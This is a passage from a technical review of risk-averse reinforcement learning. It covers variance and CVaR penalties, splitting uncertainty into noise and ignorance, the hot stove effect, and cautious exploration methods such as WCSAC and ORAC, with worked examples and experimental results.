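Some methods penalise the variance of rewards across steps because it is easier to work with than the variance of the return. Dividing the per-step variance by (1 − γ)² gives an upper limit on the variance of the discounted return, but when γ is 0.99 this multiplies it by 10,000. The per-step variance also includes predictable differences between rewards, as in the maze test by Zhang and colleagues. Luo and colleagues found that it rose from 10 to about 36 on the noise-free path in the 2023 maze when the goal reward rose from 10 to 20.

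One such method replaces each reward r with

r − λ × r² + 2 × λ × r × average reward per step

With λ at 0.1 and an average reward of -1 early in training, the goal's reward of 20 becomes -24, while an ordinary step still gives a reward of about -1. The learner then has a strong incentive to avoid the goal.

Whether to measure variance for each action or over a whole run depends on the harm. Law argued that limiting a system's overall risk is not enough in real time, because the agent has to weigh the short-term consequences of each action. That makes sense for a robot that a single bad step could destroy. For damage that builds up gradually, such as wear on a motor, variance over the whole run seems the better measure.

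### Why the whole return is hard to optimise

Ordinary reinforcement learning can plan one step at a time because the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on the rewards already collected. A variance penalty can make it depend on them. In Mannor and Tsitsiklis's example, the first reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent can then take or decline another 1. Declining it after a 1 and taking it after a 0 keeps the total at 1. Always taking it gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so keeping the total constant is the better plan if the penalty weight k is above 2. But after the first reward has arrived, taking the second 1 involves no risk, so an agent that recalculated its score at that point would abandon the plan.

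Penalizing the variance of total reward can cause time inconsistency, a conflict between the plan that is best at the start and the one that is best later. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that an agent with unexpectedly large early rewards may then seek losses to keep the variance of its total small. If damage to a robot lowers its reward, a variance penalty could therefore encourage a robot with large early rewards to damage itself.

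CVaR is time-inconsistent too. Suppose a designer judges the hillside robot by the worst half of its runs, and half of all runs start with a breakdown that costs 100. Any run with a breakdown is worse than any run without one, even if the robot falls in the latter, so the worst half consists of the runs with breakdowns. The best plan after a breakdown is then the short route, which has the higher mean. But if the robot recalculated the CVaR after the breakdown, it would choose the long route, which has a CVaR of 6 compared with 4 for the short route. When there is no breakdown, the robot has no reason under the original plan to avoid a fall, because falls in those runs don't affect the worst half.

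A learner can solve this by including its accumulated reward in the state, but this can add a continuous variable that slows planning. A popular alternative tracks a risk level between 0 and 1. It relies on another definition of CVaR, the lowest average that an opponent could produce by changing the probabilities of outcomes. For the worst 10%, the opponent can multiply any probability by up to ten, so it raises the chance of a fall from 5% to 50% and the average becomes -20. In a longer task, the opponent divides this power among the possible next states, and each state gets its own risk level.

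Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that this method can choose the wrong policy no matter how finely it divides the risk levels. In the true problem, the agent commits to a policy before the opponent responds, but the method lets the agent choose its best action after seeing the risk level. It can therefore predict a better CVaR than any policy can achieve, which is dangerous in a safety measure because it understates the risk. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, gave an example in which no single policy that tracks the risk level is best for every starting level, so they recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest.

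Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that even deciding whether a policy can reach a given mean without exceeding a given variance is NP-hard. A fast method that worked in every case would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method. In their proof, a process ends immediately with a total reward of zero half the time. Otherwise, the agent passes through a series of states and chooses whether to gain or lose the amount fixed for each one. The total has no variance only if the gains and losses cancel exactly, so to achieve this the agent must split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. This is easy for 3, 5 and 8, but the number of possible splits doubles with each number added.

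The problem is easier to solve when rewards are small whole numbers and the agent tracks its running total. For this case, Mannor and Tsitsiklis give exact and approximate algorithms whose running time grows with the size of the rewards. But on a 20 by 20 grid with 100 steps and rewards from -10 to 10, tracking the total could turn 400 states into about 800,000. If the policy ignores the running total, the problem remains hard even when all the numbers are small. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) found no existing method that solved the problem efficiently for tasks of fixed length.

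### When variance is a usable warning

Variance is most useful as a warning when returns vary mainly because of failures. A designer with some data can check this by splitting the variance into the parts that come from returns below and above the mean. On the short route, 95% comes from below. For the 10% chance of 10, only 10% does, so high variance there mostly reflects good luck. The reward must also record failures and penalize them enough that they stand out from ordinary variation. The helicopter task meets these conditions fairly well because crashes brought large penalties.

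The penalty has to be small enough that the mean still rules out harm that happens every time, so k has to be chosen after the unit of reward is fixed and checked again whenever the rewards change. A learner with a good distributional critic can use the worst outcomes directly, which avoids penalising lucky ones. Variance is mainly useful when the learner has only an ordinary critic, because it can be estimated from the critic's TD errors with little extra computation.

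Even under these conditions, the learner cannot detect danger from variance until it has experienced a failure, as with the ten lucky trips by the short route.

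## Can a learner tell noise from ignorance?

A robot that has never fallen has no data on falls from which to estimate noise, so only its ignorance can indicate the danger. Several of the methods described earlier measure noise and ignorance separately during training. OVD-Explorer and RAZER also steer the learner towards what it doesn't know and away from noise. With these methods, mistaking noise for ignorance may send the learner towards a hazard, while the opposite error keeps it away from a place it should explore.

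### Splitting the variance

The standard split comes from the law of total variance, a basic result in probability theory. For an ensemble of distributional critics, it says that

total variance = average of the critics' variances + variance of the critics' means

The average of the critics' predicted variances represents noise, which more data would not remove. The variance of their predicted means represents ignorance, because critics trained on enough data should predict the same average return.

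Suppose two equally weighted critics predict mean returns of 6 and 10, each with a variance of 4. The noise is the average of their variances, which is 4. The ignorance is the variance of their means, which is also 4 because each mean lies 2 away from their average of 8. The pooled distribution has a variance of 8, and a learner that stored only that distribution couldn't calculate how much of the 8 would disappear with more data.

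In classification, researchers split entropy instead of variance, but the idea is the same. The average entropy of the models' predictions represents noise, and the rest represents ignorance.

### Estimating the two parts

The accuracy of the split depends on the set of critics. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* and many other methods use an explicit ensemble, whose parameter count grows in proportion to the number of critics. The critics also have to differ, or they will agree even where they have no data. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) lists several ways to make them differ, such as training each on a different resampling of the data or giving each its own random starting assumptions. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021) does the latter for a driving agent by adding a fixed random network to each critic's output.

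Dropout is a substitute that takes less compute. The learner randomly switches off units in one network and measures how much the predictions vary. But this variation depends on how many units are switched off, and it doesn't necessarily shrink as the data grows.

A quantile critic predicts the return at several levels, such as the 10% and 20% quantiles. The spread of these values mixes noise with estimation error, which is one reason it made a poor exploration bonus. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2019) therefore averages each quantile across all plausible critics and measures noise as the variance of these averages. It measures ignorance as the variance across critics at each quantile, averaged over the quantiles.

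This also follows from the law of total variance, but it can give a very different answer. Take the five critics from the earlier hillside example, four of which predict a certain return of 10 for the short route while the fifth predicts a 25% chance of a fall:

| Split | Noise | Ignorance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the critics' means | 135 | 36 | 171 |
| Quantile by quantile | 27 | 144 | 171 |

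The quantile method counts disagreement about the spread of returns as ignorance, while the other method counts only disagreement about the average. If a learner added ignorance to an action's score and subtracted noise, weighting them equally, the same predictions would lower the score by 99 under one method and raise it by 117 under the other.

### Clements and colleagues' method in practice

Averaging over all plausible critics is impractical, so Clements and colleagues use two networks, trained to resemble two random draws from the critics that fit the data. They estimate ignorance as half the average squared difference between the two networks' quantiles. They estimate noise as the covariance of those quantiles, which measures how much the networks' predictions rise and fall together from one quantile to the next. Independent errors cancel out of the covariance on average. If the two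 critics with means of 6 and 10 have the same shape, the noise is again 4 but the ignorance is 8, because the formula treats the two networks as a small sample from a larger population.

For each action, the learner takes a third network's estimate of the average return, subtracts a multiple of the noise, and draws a random number from a bell curve centered on the result. The curve is wider where the learner knows less. The learner takes the action with the highest draw, so it tries unfamiliar actions more often.

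Clements and colleagues tested this on a ten-cell grid with a cliff. The path along the ledge had an average return of 4.8, but wind had a 5% chance of knocking the agent off. The safe path always returned 4. They counted falls during training, averaged over 30 runs. A quantile learner with ε-greedy exploration fell most often. A version of their learner without the noise penalty fell less often, and it fell only because it preferred the ledge. Two cautious versions learned to take the safe path, but the one that estimated noise from a single critic's spread took longer to find it and fell more often than the one that used the covariance.

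This is direct evidence that separating noise from ignorance more accurately can prevent failures during training, though in a very small environment where the agent could fall and start again. On five simplified Atari games, the version without the noise penalty scored significantly higher than three standard learners, which supports the estimate of ignorance but not that of noise.

### Hidden causes look like noise

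Noise is the uncertainty that remains after the learner has used everything it can observe, so how much there is depends on its sensors. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that even a coin toss would be partly predictable to someone who knew the coin's full physical state.

Suppose the hillside robot falls on the short route only when there is ice, which happens on 5% of mornings. Without a thermometer, the falls look random to the robot, and no amount of data will remove the variance of 171. With a thermometer, it could take the long route on icy mornings and the short route on the rest, for an average return of 9.8 and no falls. A robot that penalises noise but has no thermometer will always take the long route, for a return of 6.

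*JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce noise that people regard as irreducible, but doing so also divides up the data. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) gives a classification example in which adding a second feature reduces noise by separating the classes but increases ignorance by leaving more empty space between the data points. Similarly, a robot with a thermometer would have only about five icy trips out of 100 to learn from.

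### Unlearned values look like noise too

A learner that predicts what will happen next can observe only its total error. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, set out the standard decomposition:

average squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Here bias is the model's systematic error, and variance is how much its predictions depend on the particular data it has seen. An average squared error of 9 could come entirely from noise, or from a model that is always wrong by 3 in an environment with no noise.

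TD learning makes noise harder to tell from ignorance because its targets are estimates. Suppose an action always leads to the same next state, and the learner's estimate for that state rises steadily from 0 to 10 during training. The targets then range from 0 to 10, with a variance of about 8, although nothing in the environment is random. A learner that uses any measure based on TD errors, including controllability, can mistake this variation for noise.

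TD targets can also hide ignorance. Clements and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures only "one-step" ignorance. Both of their networks learn from the same target, so their predictions can come to match for a step that leads towards unexplored states, even though neither network has been trained on what lies beyond it. DEVOTE avoids this by learning to predict future novelty.

### Critics that agree and are wrong

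Ignorance is usually defined as uncertainty that shrinks with more data, but Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows that whether it shrinks depends on where the data comes from. In his example, a hidden switch determines what happens at one place, and all the data comes from another place, where the switch has no effect. No amount of this data reduces the learner's ignorance about the switch, but a single observation at the unvisited place can remove it. Similarly, the hillside robot would learn nothing about the short route from a million trips by the long one. A learner that avoids unfamiliar places can therefore stay ignorant about them forever, however much data it collects.

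Young then tested whether an ensemble could detect this kind of ignorance. In a version of the example with some noise, the true ignorance was 0.368, on a scale where a fair coin has an entropy of 0.693. That figure stayed the same throughout training, but the disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.231 early on to 0.00035 at the end. Each network had learned that the best prediction was 50:50, and their agreement made the uncertainty look like noise.

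That result applies to networks trained across many versions of a problem, and critics are rarely trained that way. Young also analysed a linear model trained on one dataset with too few examples to determine its parameters. In that model, disagreement at an unfamiliar point depended on how widely the designer had spread the starting weights. Doubling the spread quadrupled the reported variance with the same data. The estimate was correct only when the spread happened to match the true range of possibilities.

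### The accident that hasn't happened yet

Even a perfect method of splitting variance can't help a learner that has seen no variance. If each try has a 5% chance of a crash, 36% of learners see no crash in 20 tries (0.95^20). If ordinary runs all give the same return, these learners estimate zero variance. It takes 59 tries before 95% of learners have seen a crash, and about 3,000 if the chance is one in a thousand.

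A method that avoids only measured noise therefore gives no protection against the first accident. This fits RACER's results, in which adding caution about ignorance prevented many of the failures that remained with caution about noise alone.

Twenty safe tries are compatible with a crash rate of up to 14%, at the 95% confidence level. A learner can allow for this only if it starts with a prior, meaning some assumption about crashes made before the first try. A prior that treats every crash rate as equally likely gives an estimate of 1 in 22, or about 4.5%, after 20 safe tries. An ensemble of critics trained on 20 identical returns has no such prior unless the designer supplies one. Randomizing the critics' starting assumptions makes them differ but adds no information about how bad a crash would be.

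### Tests in reinforcement learning

Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, compared four ways of estimating uncertainty, each added to the same standard learner. Two were dropout and a plain ensemble. Deep kernel learning uses a Gaussian process on top of a neural network, and PostNet estimates how much training data lies near the current state. The tasks were balancing a pole, swinging up a two-part pendulum and landing a spacecraft, with five runs each:

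| Method | Ignorance estimate falls during training | Flags unfamiliar states well |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | No | No |
| Ensemble | No | No |
| Deep kernel learning | No | Yes |
| PostNet | Yes | Yes |

The two most popular methods failed both tests, even though the unfamiliar states were pure random numbers, which should be easy to recognise. However, the ensemble lacked the random starting assumptions that other researchers add to keep critics different from one another.

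Charpentier and colleagues then compared two ways of exploring. The learner drew a random value for each action, either from its estimate of noise or from its estimate of ignorance, and took the action with the highest value. They left out deep kernel learning because it doesn't separate the two uncertainties. Dropout, the ensemble and PostNet all learned significantly faster when they drew from the estimate of ignorance. They also needed fewer completed episodes in the pole and spacecraft tasks, where Charpentier and colleagues count each one as a failure and restart. So even the estimates that failed the tests in the table were useful for choosing actions. These tasks contain little randomness, though, so the results are weak evidence of how the methods would perform with real noise.

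### Subtracting noise from curiosity

Mavor-Parker and colleagues used an estimate of noise to deal with the noisy TV problem. Their network predicts the next observation and how noisy it will be, and the learner's bonus for exploring is

bonus = squared prediction error − η × predicted noise variance

where η is a weight. During training, the network can reduce its penalty for a large error by predicting more noise, but it pays a price for predicting noise where errors are small. In the basic version, the best noise prediction equals the average squared error. Any error that persists therefore counts as noise, even if the network is simply too small to learn the pattern.

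In simulated rooms where one action filled about half of the learner's next observation with random values, an ordinary curious learner explored far less, while the noise-subtracting learner was almost unaffected. The noise-subtracting learner also did better than three other methods, including random network distillation, in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* when one action replaced the screen with a random photograph. Without the random photographs, random network distillation did better than the noise-subtracting learner.

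The Atari game *Bank Heist* contains a natural trap of this kind. Driving out of the maze and back in moves the banks to random places, and an ordinary curious learner did this repeatedly. The noise-subtracting learner covered more of the maze but scored fewer points, because the ordinary learner gained points when banks happened to reappear on top of its car.

In all these tests, noise wasted time but did no damage. Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that their method may not remove exactly the part of the error that noise causes, and that its noise estimates become less reliable in unfamiliar territory, where a learner exploring for the first time spends most of its time.

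### The dispute over disentangling

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can separate uncertainty due to noise from uncertainty due to ignorance. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested 19 methods on image classification. Twelve of them split a total uncertainty into an estimate of noise and an estimate of ignorance. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the two estimates ranked the images in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99 (1 would mean identical rankings). Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this explains a correlation of no more than 0.45.

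A learner that avoids noise would create the same sort of correlation for itself, since it would collect the least data where the noise is greatest.

*Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, reports that estimates of noise and estimates of ignorance are about equally accurate at detecting unfamiliar inputs and at predicting disagreement between human annotators. It concludes that noise and ignorance cannot be separated exactly.

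Mucsányi and colleagues are more hopeful. They paired an ordinary classifier's uncertainty with a separate detector of unfamiliar images, and the correlation between the two was only 0.15. But the detector had trained on the same kinds of image corruption it later had to recognise, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption was stronger. A robot's designer usually can't supply examples of every unfamiliar danger for training.

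In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) object to the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" because, they argue, researchers use them for several different quantities. "Epistemic uncertainty", for example, can mean doubt about a model's parameters, or the amount by which its predictions would sharpen with unlimited data. These can differ because parameters can remain uncertain without affecting predictions. Like Young, they stress that how much uncertainty a learner can remove depends on what data it will collect.

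### Is a rough split enough?

Defenders of the split can reply that a learner only needs to rank its actions well, and some of the best evidence for this comes from Bickford Smith and colleagues' own experiments with BALD, a widely used score based on disagreement between models. In their setups, BALD estimated the uncertainty that unlimited data would remove less accurately than total entropy did, even though total entropy makes no attempt to exclude noise. Yet models that used BALD to choose their training data made better predictions. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that BALD works because it tracks how much the model will learn from the next observation, and they recommend judging methods by how well they support actual decisions. Results from Charpentier and colleagues and from OVD-Explorer, which relies on only two critics, also show that rough estimates can guide exploration.

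This defence is good when the aim is efficient learning, because a learner that mistakes noise for ignorance wastes some trials, and the extra data may correct the mistake. It is weaker when a single trial can destroy the robot, because the correction comes too late.

A learner that penalizes uncertainty from both noise and ignorance has little need to separate them. Malekzadeh and colleagues' variance penalty and RACER's CVaR, for example, both use a distribution that pools the two. *Position* mentions another option, which is to reject a prediction if either uncertainty is too high, and a robot could reject actions in the same way. Like RACER's score, this rule would still miss a danger that none of the critics predicts.

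## What does caution cost the learner?

Like the timid mice, a robot that rejects every action it is unsure about never collects the data that could show some of those actions to be safe.

### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain remarked that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March called this problem the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001).

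Suppose a risky option pays 1 or -1 with equal probability, and a safe option always pays 0. A learner starts with the risky option and switches to the safe one for good once its average from the risky option drops below 0. Half of all learners lose on the first try, switch, and keep believing the risky option is worth -1. The others keep trying it, but later losses can still make them switch. About 75% of all learners have switched after nine tries, and 92% after 99.

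The mistake doesn't reduce the learner's average reward here because both options average 0. If a win gave a reward of 1.2, the risky option would average 0.1. Half the learners would still abandon it after one try, and they would then receive 0.1 less on average in every later trial.

These learners compare only averages, and their objective has no penalty for risk. Denrell and March suggest that people and organisations that seem to dislike risk may have acquired the habit in the same way. A designer who adds a variance penalty may therefore add caution to a learner that already avoids noisy options too much.

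A learner can underestimate an option without avoiding it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) gives an example in which a learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their average is positive, it draws ten more; otherwise, it draws one more. Its final estimate, the mean of all its draws, is -0.14 on average, and 59% of learners end up with a negative estimate. The bias arises because ten more draws shrink an early average of 1 to 1/6 on average, while one more draw shrinks an early average of -1 only to -2/3.

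In general, if the learner draws k payoffs at first, then h more after a positive average or l more after a negative one, the average error is

error = −standard deviation × √k × (h − l) / (√(2π) × (k + l) × (k + h))

The error grows in proportion to the standard deviation, so a noisier option looks worse than a less noisy one with the same true mean. With a standard deviation of 5, the average estimate is -0.71.

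Bayesian estimation only partly solves the problem. Denrell proves that a Bayesian learner's estimates are correct on average across all the options it might face. But if the payoffs and the prior both follow bell curves, and learners sample more after good results, more than half of them still end up with an estimate below the prior mean.

### Evidence from people

Psychologists study the hot stove effect by asking people to choose repeatedly between two unlabelled buttons. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, had 42 students in Kyoto make 400 choices. One button always gave 3 points, and the other gave 4 points with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 3.2. The students pressed the better button 48% of the time. In an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, Barron and Erev had found a rate of 63% and concluded that the effect was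 weak.

People also tend to rely on a few past results, which often include no zeros, so the risky button can look better than it is. Fujikawa concludes that this tendency roughly cancelled out the effect in this task.

The individual records only partly fit the hot stove effect. Three students pressed the risky button exactly once, as the effect would predict if that press paid nothing. But two never pressed it, so a bad result can't explain their choice. The students also never saw what the other button would have paid, which makes it hard to separate the hot stove effect from an ordinary dislike of risk.

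Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez (2022), in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, tested this more directly with 525 people recruited online. A safe option always paid 250 points, while a risky one paid 500 or nothing. The chance of 500 rose from 1% to 100% over 100 choices for one group and fell from 100% for another. Some people saw only the result of the option they chose, and others saw both results. If early zeros alone kept people from noticing an improvement, seeing both results should have solved the problem.

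It helped only partly. The table shows how often people chose the better option in the second half:

| Risky option | Saw one result | Saw both results |
|---|---|---|
| Improving | 44% | 52% |
| Getting worse | 67% | 64% |

When people could see the results of both options, the gap between the groups fell from 23 percentage points to 12. Some people apparently stuck with an early favourite even when they could see that the other option was paying more. A learning algorithm doesn't have to do this, but it can also lack data on the options it doesn't choose.

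*A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* lists several conditions that affect how likely people are to fall into this trap, including whether they can take precautions, such as turning off the stove, and whether they learn what the option they rejected would have yielded. A robot could sometimes get that information from a simulator or another robot's records.

### Ignoring successful runs

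A cautious learner can also fail to use good results it already has. To improve the CVaR of the worst 5% of returns, a standard policy gradient method might run the current policy 400 times and learn directly from only the 20 worst runs. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this failure "blindness to success".

They demonstrate it in a maze where reaching the goal gives a reward of 16, each step subtracts 1, and an episode lasts up to 32 steps. The short route crosses a zone that has a guard in 20% of episodes, and meeting the guard brings an average penalty of 32. The short route has the best average return, but the long route does better in the worst 5% of episodes. Early in training, the worst runs are those that meet the guard or never reach the goal. If the learner happens to reach the goal by the long route, it discards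 that run.

Learning can stop completely when the worst runs all have the same return. The method weights each of these runs by the difference between its return and the 5% quantile. Suppose 90% of runs wander until the time limit and return -32. The 5% quantile is also -32, so every weight is zero and the policy doesn't change. The next batch comes from the same policy and will almost certainly have the same result.

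Greenberg and colleagues prove a limit on the learner's chance of escaping:

chance of escape ≤ updates × exp(−2 × runs per batch × (tied share − f)²)

Here f is the fraction of worst runs the learner uses, and the tied share is the fraction of runs that share the lowest return. With 400 runs per batch, f at 5% and a tied share of 25%, the chance of escape is below one in ten million even after a million updates. The result is much weaker when fewer runs tie. With a tied share of 10%, the upper bound on the chance of escape is already 13.5% for a single update. Exact ties are also less likely when rewards vary continuously.

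### Jumping off the cliff

Extreme pessimism can lead a learner to choose the outcome it is supposed to avoid. In 2003, Gaskett found that worst-case learning, the approach Heger had proposed, led an agent to jump off a cliff.

For example, suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, a fall carries a penalty of 100, and the agent could slip over the edge on any route to the goal. The agent treats a possible fall as certain, so it scores walking towards the goal by the worst possible result, which is taking some steps and then falling. If it doesn't discount later losses, jumping immediately scores higher because it avoids the penalty for those steps.

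Gaskett proposed a compromise that values the next state as a weighted average of the values of its best and worst actions. With a moderate weight on the worst action, the agent still has an incentive to reach the goal.

### Optimistic exploration within a cautious limit

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the guarded maze to test Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), which limits the CVaR of a cost that is separate from the reward. The short route has a cost of 2 without the guard and 20 with it, while the long route always has a cost of 4. If the guard appears in 15% of episodes, the short route's average cost is 4.7, within the limit of 5, but its CVaR, the average over the worst 5% of episodes, is 20. A cautious learner should therefore take the long route.

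In many runs, WCSAC took neither route to the goal. An agent that wanders until the episode ends incurs no cost, so it satisfies the cost limit without reaching the goal. McCarthy and colleagues suspect that WCSAC overestimates the cost of the long route and never gathers enough data to correct the estimate.

Their method, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), uses one policy to gather data and trains another as WCSAC does. The exploring policy starts from the action that the trained policy prefers and shifts it a limited distance in the direction that raises

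score = optimistic reward − weight × optimistic cost

The optimistic reward is the average of two critics' estimates plus a multiple of their disagreement. For the cost, ORAC lowers each predicted quantile by a multiple of the cost critics' disagreement, then calculates the CVaR. It is therefore still cautious about noise in the cost, but disagreement between critics counts in an action's favour. The weight is

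weight = λ − (limit − optimistic cost)

or zero if this is negative. λ is the penalty that WCSAC adjusts during training.

Suppose the weight λ is 2, and two critics estimate the CVaR of the long route's cost at 4 and 8. The average, 6, exceeds the limit of 5. The critics' standard deviation is 2, and ORAC subtracts twice that, as in the maze experiments, so the optimistic cost is 2 and λ drops to zero. (This assumes that the critics disagree by the same amount at every quantile.) The learner then considers only reward and may try the long route. If both critics have data from episodes with the guard and predict 20 for the short route, the optimistic cost stays at 20 and λ rises from 2 to 17. But if neither critic has such data, both may predict 2, and nothing will deter the learner from taking the short route.

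ORAC found the long route much more often. Each method had ten runs of 500,000 steps at each setting:

| Chance of a guard | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 10% | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

A learner that limited only the average cost took the short route every time. The designers helped all the methods by adding a bonus of 1 in a corner of the maze to encourage exploration of the long route.

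McCarthy and colleagues also report that ORAC learned faster, but they counted each failed run as taking 500,000 steps. Their figures imply that when the chance of a guard was 15%, successful runs took about 180,000 steps with WCSAC and 230,000 with ORAC. When the chance was 10%, they took about 250,000 with WCSAC and 204,000 with ORAC. Optimism clearly made success more likely, but it didn't consistently make successful runs faster.

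The advantage was smaller in Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. A robot had to reach a goal or press the correct button while avoiding obstacles, with a cost limit of 10 per episode. The table shows average reward, followed by the average cost in the worst fraction of episodes, over ten runs:

| Task and fraction | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, worst 50% | 33.8; 8.7 | 34.2; 8.9 |
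| Goal, worst 25% | 32.1; 10.6 | 32.8; 10.0 |
| Button, worst 50% | 14.2; 11.9 | 13.9; 9.6 |
| Button, worst 25% | 10.1; 11.4 | 11.2; 12.7 |

ORAC earned more reward in three of the four comparisons, but every difference is smaller than the margins reported with the averages. In the button task, ORAC met the limit for the worst 50% of episodes, while WCSAC did not. Neither method met the limit for the worst 25%.

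The third test, CityLearn, simulates heating and cooling in a building with occasional power cuts. The learner can't prevent a power cut, but it can prepare by charging a battery. The reward favours low demand on the electricity grid, and the cost measures departures from a comfortable temperature. The limit on cost was 720 for the worst 5% of episodes:

| Method | Reward | Average cost | Cost in worst 5% |
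|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | -606 | 773 | 861 |
| WCSAC | -1,418 | 623 | 700 |
| ORAC | -1,299 | 630 | 703 |

WCSAC's reward was 812 lower than that of the learner that limited only average cost, and ORAC recovered about 15% of this difference. Much of the rest may result from meeting a stricter limit, and better exploration can't recover that part. ORAC also had fewer temperature violations during power cuts than either of the other two learners.

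McCarthy and colleagues tested the policies at intervals during training, but they don't report how much harm the exploring policy caused. They state that ORAC doesn't guarantee safe exploration.

### How caution affects regret

Theorists have measured how much harder it is to learn a cautious policy. They define regret as the shortfall in the cautious objective, such as CVaR, rather than in average return.

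For CVaR, Wang, Kallus and Sun proved in 2023 that the worst-case regret of any algorithm must grow at least in proportion to

√(states × actions × episodes / f)

where f is the fraction of worst outcomes. With f at 10%, this is about 3.2 times as large as when every outcome counts. To reach the same average regret per episode, a learner would need about ten times as many episodes. This fits the intuition that only one outcome in ten says much about the worst 10%. Their algorithm matches the bound, apart from logarithmic factors, if the returns satisfy a continuity condition. Without that condition, they prove a weaker guarantee in which regret grows with 1/f instead of 1/√f.

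Exponential utility can be far more demanding. Fei and colleagues showed in 2020 that the worst-case regret must grow exponentially with the risk parameter β times the episode length, and in 2021 they improved their algorithms' guarantees. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the later guarantees include the factor

(exp(x) − 1) / x, where x = β × episode length

This factor is about 1.7 when x is 1, 29 when x is 5, and 2,200 when x is 10. It is so large when x is 10 because the worst possible return then counts about 22,000 times as much as the best. A failure that happens once in 22,000 episodes can therefore noticeably change the score, and a learner may need tens of thousands of episodes to see one.

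These are worst-case results for small environments, and many real tasks will be easier. Both groups' algorithms control regret for a cautious goal by exploring optimistically, with bonuses for actions that have little data. Like Keramati and colleagues' CVaR learner, they aim for a cautious final policy but don't gather information cautiously. The bounds therefore describe how quickly a learner can find a cautious policy if it survives its experiments, but not how many times it will crash along the way.

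### When caution helps learning

Some experiments seem to contradict this. Gehring and Precup's cautious learners kept a helicopter in the air longer, and RACER reached a higher final speed than ordinary learners while crashing less.

Both tasks carry heavy penalties for mistakes, but a crash also ends the helicopter episode, so an early crash leaves the learner with less experience. Gehring and Precup also point out that crashes make it hard to tell which actions were bad. The learner may put the helicopter into an unstable position, respond with the best possible recovery, and still crash, so the recovery gets some of the blame. In the guarded maze, the guard takes points but doesn't end the episode, so a bold learner loses little opportunity to learn.

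On real equipment, a crash can end training. Law observes that ordinary reinforcement learning takes place over "multiple reincarnations of the agent", which are rarely possible with real machines. Without them, a cautious learner that finds a mediocre policy has still learned more than a bold one that destroys itself on its first attempt.

Caution also holds the learner back less when the same situations recur, as they do in helicopter flight, because the learner can return to a doubtful action once it knows more. Controllability encourages this to some extent, because TD errors shrink as the value estimates improve. But the learner may still never try the action again. The guarded maze restarts after every episode, yet WCSAC often failed to find the long route, and the most cautious helicopter learner also ended up with a suboptimal policy.

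The frequency of rewards matters too. RACER's car earns reward for speed throughout each run, so it can improve by driving slightly faster. In the guarded maze, the only large reward is at the goal, and a small change to an aimless path usually won't reveal it. ORAC's results fit this explanation, since optimism made a large difference in the maze but little in Safety-Gymnasium, where the robot earns reward for each bit of progress towards its target. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reward frequency.

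### Bold first or cautious first

A learner can change its level of caution during training. Mihatsch and Neuneier suggested starting boldly, and the strongest evidence for becoming more cautious later comes from Greenberg and colleagues. Their learner starts by using all of its runs and gradually narrows to the worst ones, such as the worst 5%. Successful runs can then influence the policy before the learner begins to ignore them.

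The CeSoR algorithm also changes the training conditions so that difficult episodes happen more often, then reweights the results to correct for this. In the maze, it can make the guard appear more frequently and charge a higher fee. If the learner could sample directly from the worst fraction f of outcomes, the variance of its updates would fall to at most f times the original, which would make up for the data that a CVaR method normally wastes. Changing the training conditions requires some control over the environment, which is easy in a simulator and sometimes possible elsewhere. For instance, a designer could collect more driving data at dangerous times of day.

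In tests on the maze, a driving task and a computer-server task, CeSoR learned faster than the standard CVaR method and achieved a better average return and a better CVaR. In sample runs of the driving task, the learner that maximised average return had an accident, the standard CVaR learner kept an unnecessarily long distance from the car ahead, and CeSoR kept a shorter but still safe distance. Both CeSoR and ORAC take the most risk at the start of training, when the learner has the least information about the dangers. ORAC does this because its maximum shift towards optimistic actions shrinks to zero over training.

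Geibel proposed starting cautiously instead. Geibel and Wysotzki reported in 2005 that such a method worked for controlling a tank with random inflows. RACER provides more direct evidence about failures during training. Without its gradually rising speed limits, the car rolled over much more often and ended up hardly any faster. However, starting cautiously in that task relied on the designers' knowledge that low speeds were fairly safe.

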